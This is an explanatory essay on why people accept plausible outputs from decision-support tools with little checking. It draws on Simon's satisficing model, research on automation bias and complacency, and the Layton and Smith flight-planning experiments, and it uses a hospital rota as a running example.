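# Why people accept plausible outputs from decision-support tools with little checking

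## Satisficing, checking and decision-support tools: the basic ideas

A decision-support tool is software that proposes or evaluates a decision, such as a staff schedule, a delivery route or a diagnosis, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. This arrangement only makes sense if the person checks the output before acting on it, but people often check very little. They accept the first output that seems satisfactory and scrutinise it less than they would their own work. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have described this behaviour in pilots since the 1990s, and later in doctors, pathologists and soldiers.

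The terms used to describe accepting outputs with little checking come from different fields. "Satisficing" comes from economics and psychology and means settling on an option that is good enough. "Automation bias", "complacency" and "over-reliance" come from studies of cockpits and control rooms. The terms overlap, and writers often use them interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell what a person did wrong, or whether they did anything wrong.

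Suppose a hospital ward manager receives a weekly rota for 20 nurses from a scheduling tool. The tool has data on contract hours, rest periods, leave and minimum staffing, and this week's rota satisfies all four. The ward also requires a newly qualified nurse on nights to have a named senior nurse on the same shift, but nobody entered that rule into the tool. The rota puts a newly qualified nurse on Thursday night and her named senior on days.

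Nothing on the screen looks wrong. Every shift has enough people and everyone's hours add up. This is a plausible-looking output, meaning one with no visible sign of error, whether or not it is correct. The rule about seniors is a hidden constraint, a real requirement that is missing from both the tool's model and its display. The manager knows the rule, but she may not think of it before she presses "approve".

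### Simon's model of satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon questioned the assumption in 1950s economics that people know their options, work out what each would lead to and pick the best. He argued that there was no evidence that people do these computations in choices of any complexity, and he proposed a much cruder model. In it, the value of an outcome, V(s), is 1 if the outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The boundary between the two is the acceptance threshold, which Simon called the aspiration level, a term he borrowed from psychology.

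His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. The seller accepts the first offer of at least $15,000 and stops looking, so never learns whether someone would have offered $25,000 a week later.

In *Satisficing*, a review of six decades of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reduce the model to three steps: set a threshold, search until an option meets it, and if none does within a fixed period, change the threshold and keep searching. They also note that Simon did not name the procedure in his 1955 paper. He introduced the word "satisficing" a year later, in a follow-up article showing that an organism with very limited mental abilities could survive this way.

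The third step matters because the threshold rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Simon repeated this point in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), and contrasted benign environments with harsh ones. A person who finds nothing acceptable can look for more options instead of lowering the standard, and Simon (1955) expected persistent people to rely more on searching.

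In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out where the house seller should set the threshold. The best acceptance price on any day equals the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing that day and choosing well afterwards. If each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day, the last day's offer averages $15,000. That makes $15,000 the right threshold on the day before. A seller with two days left therefore has a one-in-three chance of getting $20,000 and otherwise expects $15,000. This averages about $16,667, which is the right threshold one day earlier, so the threshold falls as the deadline approaches.

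To do this, the seller needs the odds of every offer on every remaining day, and hardly anyone has them. Simon's more realistic seller starts high and adjusts as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities. Used-car dealers appear to do much the same. In a 2016 study that Artinger and colleagues summarise, nearly all of them started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. In a laboratory experiment, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) had people choose among options whose values they had to work out from positive and negative numbers. A satisficing model described their behaviour best, as they moved from worse options to better ones and stopped at the first that passed their threshold. Both studies support the general model, but neither involved a tool that produces a finished plan, so they provide no direct evidence about rotas.

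A rota has to be acceptable in several respects at once. Simon gave each respect its own threshold and called an option satisfactory only if its value in every respect met that threshold (V<sub>i</sub> ≥ k<sub>i</sub> for every i). Generous rest periods therefore cannot make up for an understaffed Sunday. But the test covers only the respects on the manager's list. If she checks four and does not think of a fifth, supervision on nights, a rota that meets the other four thresholds will pass even if nights are unsupervised.

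Artinger and colleagues argue that satisficing tends to do worse than optimisation when the chooser knows all the options and their odds, but can do better than more elaborate methods when the chooser does not, or when the problem is too large to solve. They list scheduling among the problems that can be too large. If each of 20 nurses on a ward can work an early, late or night shift or have the day off, on each of seven days, there are 4<sup>140</sup> possible rotas, a number with 85 digits. Most of them break some rule, but the rest are still too many to inspect one by one, so it is sensible for a manager to look for a rota that is good enough.

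The software gets around the difficulty by simplifying the problem. Simon observed in the lecture that people who build decision models can look for the best solution in a simplified world or a satisfactory one in a more realistic world. The rota may well be the best available for a ward with four rules, where any nurse can stand in for any other, but the manager has to run a ward with five. Simon had already written in 1955 that gaps between a chooser's simplified model and reality explain much of what organisations do. He had in mind simplifications that people make for themselves, whereas somebody else made the ones in the software, possibly years ago, and the manager may have no idea where they are.

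### A good-enough rota and a good-enough look

The threshold described so far applies to the rota. A person can also settle for a "good enough" amount of checking, and the two are easy to confuse.

The 1955 paper already treats how far to investigate an option as part of the decision, since a chooser often does not know what the option will lead to and finding out takes effort. Artinger and colleagues also distinguish searching through alternatives from searching through the possible consequences of alternatives the chooser already has. Checking a tool's output is the second kind of search. The user's checking effort is the time, attention and information this takes, and at some point she decides she has looked enough.

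The manager can set very different standards for the rota and for her check of it. She might run the software five times to get the fairest spread of weekends, then check the rota she picks for only ten seconds. She is close to optimising on the solution but satisficing on the check. A colleague on the next ward takes the first workable rota but reads down every night shift name by name. The colleague catches the problem on Thursday, which the manager misses despite her higher standards for the rota.

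Simon was not writing about people who check the output of machines, and his account fits them imperfectly in one respect. His seller can see the price in an offer and knows at once whether it meets the threshold, but the manager has to check the rota to find out whether it is safe on Thursday night. Her judgement of the rota is therefore only as good as her check, and a demanding standard for rotas does very little if she has barely read the one she is judging. Her standard for checking depends on how much time and effort a check takes and what she expects to find.

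### Automation bias, complacency and over-reliance

Automation bias means following a tool's advice, or treating the absence of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of actively looking for evidence. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) take the idea from a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, who divided the resulting errors into two kinds.

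An error of commission is following wrong advice. In an earlier simulator study by the same group, an automated checklist told pilots facing an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. An error of omission is missing something because the tool did not flag it. For example, a pilot on autopilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading visibly differs from the altitude in the flight plan.

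The distinction is clear for alarms but less clear for whole plans. When the manager approves the rota, she follows a wrong instruction (put this nurse on Thursday night) and also misses a problem that produced no warning. Her error fits either description, because a finished plan is advice about everything in it, and the absence of red cells means there is no warning about anything else. Counts of the two kinds of error from cockpit studies therefore do not apply directly to scheduling tools.

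Satisficing is a rule for when to stop, and it does not require a machine. A manager who draws up the rota by hand and stops at the first workable version is satisficing. Automation bias, by contrast, requires a tool and, according to Jovchevski and colleagues, contrary evidence that the user could have consulted. On their account, a mistake made without such evidence available is not automation bias.

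Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants. The manager satisfices on checking when she stops looking, but she is complacent only if she stops too early. Nobody can judge that just from watching her glance at a screen, because it depends on how often the software makes mistakes. The glance might be about right if the software produces one bad rota in ten years, but not if it produces one a month. In experiments, researchers often use a more practical test and ask whether people detect fewer malfunctions with the automation running than when they do the task by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such experiments, found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

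Over-reliance, finally, is accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, whatever led the person to accept it. The manager could check exactly as much as the software's record justifies and still approve the rota with the bad Thursday, which is over-reliance without complacency. If she approved a year of rotas unread and they all happened to be right, she would be complacent but would not have over-relied on the software.

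Published papers use these terms more loosely. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, treat over-reliance as a form of misuse that can lead to monitoring failures and decision biases, so over-reliance comes before the error. The policy brief *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely, which merges the two terms. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey hold that automation bias produces both kinds of error. A rate of "automation bias" in one paper may therefore include something that has a different name in another.

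### Evidence nobody consulted, and evidence somebody overrode

The manager may approve the rota without checking who is working together on Thursday night. Or she may check, notice that the senior nurse is missing, and approve it anyway because she assumes the software has accounted for that. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. Satisficing on the check explains the first quite well but not the second, since the manager has already looked and seen that the nurse is missing.

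Their example of the weak form is a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. When the system's advice was wrong, omission errors in the simpler scenarios rose by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with having no advice. This was partly because the students consulted less of the information that could have shown them the advice was wrong.

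Their example of the strong form is a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. The switch made the answer better 29 times and worse 38 times. Those 38 cases, 7% of the assisted estimates, count as automation bias.

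A sceptic can reply that it is reasonable for an expert to defer when she is unsure of her own estimate and has seen the system do well. Rosbach and colleagues did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that whether trust is well placed depends on what the system can do, however confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who is unsure of his own favourable view of an applicant and defers to a risk score, although he knows that its data underrepresent people with this applicant's kind of income. That seems right about the loan officer, who had a specific reason to distrust the score. It is less convincing about the pathologists. The same act of deference counts as bias in 38 cases and as good use of advice in 29, depending only on the outcome, so the 7% figure measures over-reliance.

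An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), described in the same paper, gives better evidence for the strong form. Players studied a stranger's past choices, then decided whether to cooperate with that stranger. Among those who had judged the stranger "very likely" to defect, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert made no significant difference. These players had formed a firm view from evidence in front of them, so lack of confidence explains much less here, though a trust game between strangers is very different from work on a hospital ward.

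Both forms require contrary evidence to be within reach. Jovchevski and colleagues define this as information that a person with the expertise of the role could recognise as contradictory if she put her mind to it. Information that would take unreasonable effort to get does not count. The ward manager has contrary evidence within reach because the names are on the rota, and she knows who qualified in September and who supervises whom. If the nurse had transferred in on Wednesday and nobody had told the manager that she was newly qualified, approving the rota would still be over-reliance, because the manager would have accepted a wrong rota, but it would not be automation bias of either form.

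## How a ready-made plan shortens the search for alternatives

A person who stops at the first satisfactory option, as Simon's house seller does, may choose differently if the options arrive in a different order. People who plan a route or a rota by hand decide which options to consider first. When a tool opens with a finished plan, users always see that plan first, and if it looks good enough they may not think of another.

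In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) compared airline pilots who received or requested a computer-generated route with pilots who had to draw their own from the same data. The pilots thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could record what they considered as well as what they chose.

### Three versions of one tool

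Airliners rarely follow their original flight plan exactly. When storms develop or traffic builds up, the crew and the airline's dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground, have to work out a change. Routes run along airways between navigational points called waypoints, and there are usually a great many ways around a storm. Choosing one means trading off safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort.

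The tool in the experiment ran on two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, the waypoints and the weather, either current or forecast an hour ahead, and the pilot could zoom in on any part of it. The other listed the turbulence or wind on each leg of a route, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, flying time, distance and fuel left at the end. Every pilot had all of this. The three versions differed in where the routes came from:

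- Pilots in the sketching group drew a route by clicking on one waypoint after another, and the computer filled in altitudes, times and fuel.
- Pilots in the request group could draw routes too, but they could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- Pilots in the automatic group had both of these functions, and a computer-generated route was already on the screen when each case began. The computer had looked for a route with no predicted turbulence or precipitation at all. The experimenters told the pilots that they could accept it, keep the original route or develop their own.

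Thirty pilots from eight major airlines took part, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten to each version, trained them for about an hour and a half, and gave them all the same four cases in the same order. They found no apparent link between the pilots' performance and their flying or computer experience.

### The Portland flight

In the first case, the pilots were five minutes out of Portland, heading for Northbrook, near Chicago, with a solid line of thunderstorms across their route. The storm tops reached 37,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000. All 30 pilots decided to go around the northern end of the line.

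The pilots' routes differed in how far they stayed from the storm. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the request and automatic groups took the computer's route. Only two of the ten pilots in the sketching group did, while six chose a route farther north. Differences this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 200 experiments.

The sketchers also searched more widely. Layton and colleagues counted how many pilots worked out actual flight plans in both classes of solution, routes north of the storm and routes south of it. Four of the ten sketchers did, but none of the other 20 pilots did. Six sketchers worked out more than one specific route, compared with one pilot in the request group and one in the automatic group.

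The 20 pilots with computer-generated routes opened mostly the same displays as the ten sketchers but came away with different concerns. Similar numbers in each group looked at the weather fronts, the radar and the winds. The one clear difference was in the airways, which all ten sketchers displayed, compared with nine of the request group and only five of the automatic group. The other five pilots in the automatic group settled on a route without displaying the airways around it.

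Layton and colleagues trace this to one waypoint, marked DPR on the map. From DPR a pilot could carry on to a waypoint well clear of the storm, or turn south towards the destination, which saved fuel but passed close to the forecast storm. Their explanation has three steps:

1. A sketching pilot had to build the route one leg at a time.
2. When he reached DPR he had to choose the next leg, so he zoomed in on that part of the map.
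3. The enlarged map showed how near the southern leg came to the storm, and because he was choosing between the legs at that moment, he began to consider that the forecast might be wrong.

The recordings fit this account. Sketchers who went farther north made remarks such as "If the system moved further north and the thunderstorms started to pop up". In the other groups, 18 of the 20 pilots decided from the map of the whole country that the computer's route looked all right. The computer had already chosen the leg out of DPR, so they had no reason to look closely there.

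One pilot in the request group had decided to go north before he asked the computer for anything. When the route appeared, he said it looked like about what he would have had in mind. But his own plan was only to go north, and the risk was in the details, which the computer had supplied.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes a 1979 study by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth that helps explain this. People planning a day of errands worked at several levels of detail at once instead of settling the outline first, and things they noticed along the way shaped the rest of the plan. A person who receives a complete plan skips the detailed work and has fewer chances to notice anything. With a finished rota, the ward manager never has to choose somebody to work alongside the newly qualified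 nurse on Thursday night. If she filled the night shifts herself, she would have to make that choice, and the rule about senior nurses would probably come to mind then.

The three-step account is plausible, but Layton and colleagues devised it after seeing the results. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about forecast error, but did not realise that this applied to the Portland flight. They admit that, as designers, they had overlooked the uncertainty in the weather much as their pilots did. The experiment also never had pilots zoom in on the computer's route without drawing a route themselves, so it cannot separate the effect of drawing from the effect of looking closely.

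Nobody was harmed in the hypothetical Portland flight, and Layton and colleagues considered both the computer's route and the wider ones reasonable. Working independently also had a drawback, since two of the sketchers wasted fuel by leaving the original route later than they could have. The case shows that a ready-made route changes how people search and what they choose, but not that it makes their choices worse.

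### The Cheyenne flight

The third case was meant to show what happens when the computer's route is bad. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, thunderstorms covered a wide area, some reaching 43,000 feet, and a pilot could try to pass them to the east or west. The computer's route went east, between two severe storms that could have grown and merged, and very close to the forecast position of an intense storm.

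The computer proposed this route because it treated the forecast as certain. It counted a narrow gap between two thunderstorms as clear air as long as the forecast put no rain or turbulence there. This is an example of brittleness, the tendency of a tool to give poor outputs in situations its designers did not model. The strict default settings, which allowed no predicted bad weather, made this problem worse. When a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer found the western route, which Layton and colleagues thought more reasonable.

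One of the ten sketchers chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten pilots in the request group and four of the ten in the automatic group. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group, who had received a route without asking for it, worked out routes in more than one class, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the request group. This makes it hard to explain the automatic group's four eastern choices as simple acceptance of what was on the screen.

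Several of the pilots looked at the eastern route, produced a western one and called up the turbulence forecast, which showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the western route. They rejected the western route for that reason alone. No other alternative occurred to them, so they went back to the eastern route the computer had suggested. Layton and colleagues do not say how many pilots "several" is, but it is at most four, since only four ended up going east. The other six found a different route.

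Rejecting an option because it fails in one respect can be reasonable, and Simon's model requires it. The problem on the Cheyenne flight was which criteria the pilots used. The computer had built the eastern route to avoid all predicted turbulence, so that route was bound to look better on a display of predicted turbulence. Its real weakness was that the prediction might be wrong, and the display gave no indication of this. A pilot who compared the two routes on turbulence was checking the computer's answer against the same faulty forecast the computer had used.

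Pilots in the automatic group could also stop searching without ever deciding that the plan was good, because a pilot who rejected the western route still had a complete plan on the screen. A sketcher who disliked his first route had nothing to fly until he drew another, and two of the sketchers made six attempts each before settling on one.

One pilot who had gone through this sequence said in the debriefing that he would have preferred the western route to the eastern one he had chosen. He evidently knew enough to reject the suggestion but did not use that knowledge when he made his choice. However, a debriefing can prompt second thoughts, and a sketcher who had arrived at the eastern route on his own said much the same.

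### Why "overreliance" explains so little

Layton and colleagues call labels such as "overreliant" and "overtrusting" shallow because they don't explain how the tool's design affected the pilots' thinking. Designers who hear only that pilots over-relied on the computer might add a warning, retrain the pilots or remove the function. Learning that the pilots never looked closely at the flight leg out of DPR would show them which part of the display to change.

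The label is also misleading about the Cheyenne flight, where pilots who accepted the bad route had put in some effort. They had generated and evaluated an alternative, so they had already done what a reminder to consider other options would have prompted.

It is still accurate to call the four pilots over-reliant, in the sense that they accepted a wrong output. But the term describes what they did without explaining why, so it is a mistake to write that they accepted a bad route because they were over-reliant.

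General labels have some value, though. An explanation based on one waypoint and one storm is hard to apply to a hospital rota or a delivery schedule, and a designer cannot work through every situation in advance. Layton and colleagues' general prediction, that people think less about forecast error when the computer supplies the route, held even in a case where they had not thought to apply it. Their advice to predict users' thinking scenario by scenario would have been harder to follow, since they had missed this case themselves.

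### Four pilots against one

The experiment's best-known figure is among its least well supported. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group accepted it, compared with one of ten in the sketching group. If the design made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still appear about three times in ten, by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. Adding the request group, where three of ten accepted it, makes the comparison seven of 20 against one of ten, still well within the range of chance. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for the comparison.

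The count also depends on what qualifies as a poor plan. One of the nine sketchers who avoided the eastern route went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. If that plan also counts as poor, the comparison is four against two.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the bad suggestion from that of the good ones before it, because everyone took the cases in the same order. By the Cheyenne flight, the automatic group had already seen two acceptable suggestions, which may have made them more willing to accept a third.

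The Portland result is much stronger statistically, because 18 of 20 pilots took the computer's route when only two of ten arrived at it by themselves. We can safely say that people are more likely to choose a route when it is offered ready-made. It is much harder to say how often this leads to a serious mistake, because the evidence comes from 30 pilots and one bad suggestion, and particularly because none of the pilots had to fly the route they chose.

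### When the search actually got shorter

The pattern in the exploration counts is less clear across all four cases than in the Portland flight alone. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group worked out routes in more than one class.

| Flight | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
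| Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Over the four flights, the totals were 23 out of a possible 40 for the sketching group, 22 for the automatic group and 13 for the request group. On these figures, having a route on the screen from the start did not reduce exploration overall. It reduced exploration on the Portland flight and, to a lesser extent, on the Oakland flight, but was associated with more exploration on the last two, although the difference on the Albuquerque flight could easily be chance.

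Part of this may come from the counting method. A pilot in the automatic group already had one route, so he probably needed only one more to qualify, whereas a sketcher had to draw two. That would inflate the automatic group's numbers on every flight, but its count on the Portland flight was still zero.

Satisficing is a better explanation for the change. On the Portland flight, the computer's route was shorter than the original and avoided the weather, so it passed every test the pilots thought of and they stopped looking. On the Cheyenne flight, every route was worrying. When a first option does not clearly meet their threshold, people should look for others, and these pilots did. Layton and colleagues do not offer this interpretation, and they did not measure anyone's threshold, but it accounts for both results without assuming that pilots were lazier on one flight than on the other. It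 also implies that a ready-made plan cuts the search most when the plan looks good, even if it has a flaw nobody can see and people need an alternative.

The low figures for the request group are harder to explain. These pilots explored the least, even though asking for a route sounds more active than receiving one. A route that met limits they had set themselves may have felt like their own answer, or drawing a second route may have seemed like a lot of work compared with asking the computer. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

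### What the sketchers got wrong

The sketching group sometimes planned poorly. On the Oakland flight, the pilots could go north or south of a line of storms. The southern storm looked smaller, which made the southern route tempting, but that route had headwinds and the northern one had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Nine of the ten pilots in the request group and all ten in the automatic group went north, where the computer's route lay.

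Three pilots in the sketching group never opened the wind display. Seven of the ten pilots in the request group didn't open it either, yet almost all of that group still went the right way. An incomplete check does no damage when the plan is sound. The habit is therefore hard to notice, because on most days someone who skips the wind display gets the same result as someone who reads it.

Exploring more routes did not guarantee a better choice either. Eight of the ten sketchers had worked out routes on both sides of the storm, so at least two of the four who chose a southern route had a northern one to compare it with.

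The sketcher who chose the eastern route on the Cheyenne flight shows how the leg-by-leg method can mislead. He zoomed in near the start of the route, saw storms forecast south of Pueblo, and picked the next waypoint because it was farther from them. There he again picked the leg that looked best locally. After a few such sensible decisions, his route ran through the gap between the two severe storms, and he never compared the whole route with a western one. Layton and colleagues describe this as elimination by aspects, a strategy the psychologist Amos Tversky identified in 1972, in which people discard options based on one feature at a time. The sketcher also used the forecast for a part of the flight where the current weather mattered, and the current weather showed no storms there.

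Zooming in and choosing one leg at a time made pilots more careful about the weather on the Portland flight, but it kept one pilot on the Cheyenne flight from seeing the problem as a whole. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the principle that designers should limit automation to keep people involved. They call it too simplistic because an involved person can still produce a bad plan and may not explore any more alternatives than an uninvolved one.

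The design had no clear effect on the Albuquerque flight, the last of the four. A northern route around an isolated storm was slightly quicker, but it broke the pilots' rule of thumb about passing upwind of thunderstorms. A southern route used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer. Seven pilots in the automatic group went north, as the computer suggested, and so did five in each of the other groups. Ten of the 30 went south, accepting the extra fuel and time for a wider margin. There were only a few realistic options in this case, so pilots without a suggestion could easily find them all, and the choice depended on how much each pilot wanted to avoid the storm.

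In three of the four cases, every plan the pilots chose was acceptable. The pilots liked the tool, and one said of his colleagues in airline operations, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." An airline that looked only at ordinary days would see no cause for concern in the automatic routes, only quicker planning and better fuel figures.

Later research describes the same trade-off more generally. In *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) discuss the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. As software takes over more of a task, performance improves and workload falls while the automation works as intended, but performance suffers more when it fails. The effect emerged from a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of earlier experiments. In 2019 Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether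 it applies to complex work in real settings, and Wickens and colleagues reply that the pair had not properly tested it. The flight-planning results lean towards the trade-off, with a benefit on the Oakland flight and a harm on the Cheyenne flight, but the evidence of harm comes from comparing four pilots with one.

### The dispatchers

The same group of researchers ran an identical experiment with a larger sample of 27 airline dispatchers, reported in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993). Dispatchers are an important group to test because planning and changing routes is a central part of their job, whereas pilots do it while flying the aircraft.

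*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) reported on 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots who used the three versions of the tool. These numbers match the two earlier samples, so the paper probably combines them. If so, it extends the finding to dispatchers but does not independently confirm the 1994 results, because the pilots are the same.

Designers know that their tools will be brittle in some situations, so they leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to spot bad output. Smith and colleagues (1997) examined this safeguard and concluded that the tool's own role affects how well it works. A suggestion that arrives while a person is still working out the problem can influence how they understand the situation as well as how they rate the options. This makes the safeguard weaker than it looks, because the person may already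 be seeing the problem the way the computer's plan presents it.

The emphasis on an early suggestion goes slightly beyond what the pilot data support. If timing mattered much, the request group, who could study the weather before asking for a route, should have done clearly better than the automatic group. On the Portland flight, both groups accepted the computer's route equally often. On the Cheyenne flight, three pilots in the request group and four in the automatic group chose the bad route. But pilots in the request group could ask whenever they liked, and some asked after only a brief look at the weather. No one had to finish their own route before seeing the computer's, so a designer would need to test that arrangement before requiring people to plan first as a safeguard.

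## The cost of a check and what the user expects from it

The pilots who judged the computer's Portland route from the map of the whole country could have zoomed in on the storm with very little effort, but they would have needed a reason to think it was worth doing. People skip a check because it takes too much effort, because they don't expect it to find anything, or both.

### When a check is worth making

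A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, and d is the chance that the check finds an error if there is one. L is the loss the user avoids by finding the error in time, and c is the cost of the check, which is mostly the user's own time.

Suppose a bad rota costs the hospital ward £2,000 and one rota in 20 is bad. The manager can glance at the rota, which costs £5 of her time and catches 20% of bad rotas, or check it fully, which costs £60 and catches 80%. The glance saves an average of £20 per rota (0.05 × 0.2 × £2,000). The table shows this calculation for both checks, and for a tool that produces slightly fewer bad rotas.

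| Chance of a bad rota | Check | Average saving | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Glance | £20 | £5 | £15 |
| 5% | Full check | £80 | £60 | £20 |
| 3% | Glance | £12 | £5 | £7 |
| 3% | Full check | £48 | £60 | −£12 |

The full check is the better of the two options only when p, the share of rotas that are bad, is above about 4.6%, so it is worth paying for at 5% and a waste of money at 3%. The manager can only learn p from the rotas she has seen, and a year of weekly rotas contains on average 2.6 bad ones at 5% and 1.6 at 3%. She could work there for years without being able to tell which rate applies.

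She can also be wrong about d. When a page looks tidy, she can easily believe that a glance finds 60% of errors. At p = 5%, the glance would then seem to be worth £55, compared with £20 for the full check, so she would drop the full check. The mistake would cost only £5 a week on average, which is hard to notice in the accounts, but she would miss four in five bad rotas instead of one in five.

A manager who glances first has very little reason to go on to a full check, even if her beliefs are accurate. Suppose five of 100 rotas are bad and the glance finds one, leaving four among the other 99. If the full check finds everything a glance finds and three more, doing it after the glance is worth 3/99 × £2,000, or about £61, per rota and costs £60. Slightly overestimating how much the glance catches, or having a tiring morning, is enough to make her stop.

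Under this rule, the manager may have skipped the check because she correctly judged that it was not worth the time. She may also have used a wrong value for p or d, in which case telling her to be more diligent will not help much.

### Counting the steps in a decision

Psychologists have studied c more closely than the other three quantities. In their effort-accuracy account of decisions, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson proposed that people know several ways of making a choice and pick one by weighing the effort it takes against how good the result is likely to be. To test this, researchers need a measure of effort that works for very different methods.

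Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, broke each method down into small mental steps, such as reading a number, comparing two numbers, adding, multiplying and discarding an option. The effort of a method is then the number of steps it needs, with a weight for each kind of step. One of their examples is a choice among three job candidates:

| | Leadership | Motivation | Creativity | Experience |
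|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Minimum score | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Candidate A | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Candidate B | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Candidate C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The laborious method, weighted adding, multiplies every score by its importance and adds up the results for each candidate. Here it takes 24 reads, 12 multiplications, nine additions and two comparisons, and A wins with 112 points to B's 93.

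Elimination by aspects, which one of the sketching pilots used on the Cheyenne flight, skips the arithmetic. The chooser finds the most important quality, experience, and discards C for falling below the minimum. Both remaining candidates pass on motivation, the next quality. A then scores 6 on leadership, below the minimum of 7, so B gets the job. This takes 19 reads, 13 comparisons and four eliminations. Skipping the arithmetic changes who is chosen, and the chooser never looks at B's poor score for creativity.

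Bettman and colleagues trained seven adults in six methods of choosing, including Simon's satisficing rule, and each person made 20 choices with each method. The numbers were hidden until the person pointed at them with a mouse, and the software revealed them only in the order the method required, so the researchers knew which steps each choice involved. They estimated that reading a number took about 1.2 seconds, adding took 0.8 and multiplying took 2.2. With six candidates and four qualities, weighted adding took 155 seconds on average, satisficing 63 and elimination by aspects 31.

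The weighted count of steps, together with adjustments for the person and practice, accounted for 84% of the variation in decision times. A count of reads alone accounted for 75%, so effort depends on what people do with information as well as how much of it they look at. The fit to people's own ratings of effort was much weaker, at 59%, and those ratings correlated only weakly with the time taken (0.29).

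This is good evidence that some methods take more effort than others, but it does not show that effort affects which method people choose, because the participants had to use the one they were given. In a final session they could choose freely, and the three people slowest at arithmetic searched in a way that suggested they used more shortcuts than the other four. Bettman and colleagues rightly call this only suggestive. They also describe separate work in which they simulated the methods on a computer. Some shortcuts were nearly as accurate as the laborious method and took much less effort, but none did well on every kind of problem. People given the same kinds of problem changed methods in roughly the way the simulation predicted, including under time pressure.

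Checking a rota also involves several steps. To find out whether the newly qualified nurses are working with their seniors, the manager reads the names on seven night shifts and compares each pair with what she remembers. This is quick if she knows to look for it. A full check takes much longer because she does not know which rule the software has broken, so she has to do the same for every rule she can think of.

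### What people did with the effort a tool saved

A tool that takes over reading and arithmetic saves its user time. Designers of early decision-support tools expected people to use that time for deeper analysis and so make better decisions. Information systems researchers Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat suspected that people would simply spend less time on each decision.

Todd's 1988 dissertation, *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids*, tested the two predictions against each other in three experiments. People thought aloud while choosing one option from a set, with or without a computer aid. The sets had 5 or 10 options in the first experiment and 10 or 20 in the second. In the second experiment, almost everyone with the aid used elimination by aspects, while those without it mostly used the conjunctive rule, which is Simon's satisficing applied to several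 criteria at once. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much information they processed.

Todd and Benbasat (1992), in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, found in two experiments that people with a decision aid used no more information than people without one. They write that their subjects "behaved as if effort minimization was an important consideration". The aided users looked at about as much information as the others, so they had not become careless, but they did not use the extra capacity the aid gave them to do more analysis.

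People might have stuck to elimination only because the aid did not help enough with any better method. Todd's third experiment tested this by making elimination harder and a more thorough method easier. The thorough method compares options on every criterion and adds up the differences. People moved towards whichever method the aid made easier, and there was some evidence that they would use the thorough method once it took little enough effort. *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids* (Todd and Benbasat, 1991) also reports three experiments with this result. The titles and designs match, so the published papers probably draw on the experiments in the dissertation and should not count as separate confirmations.

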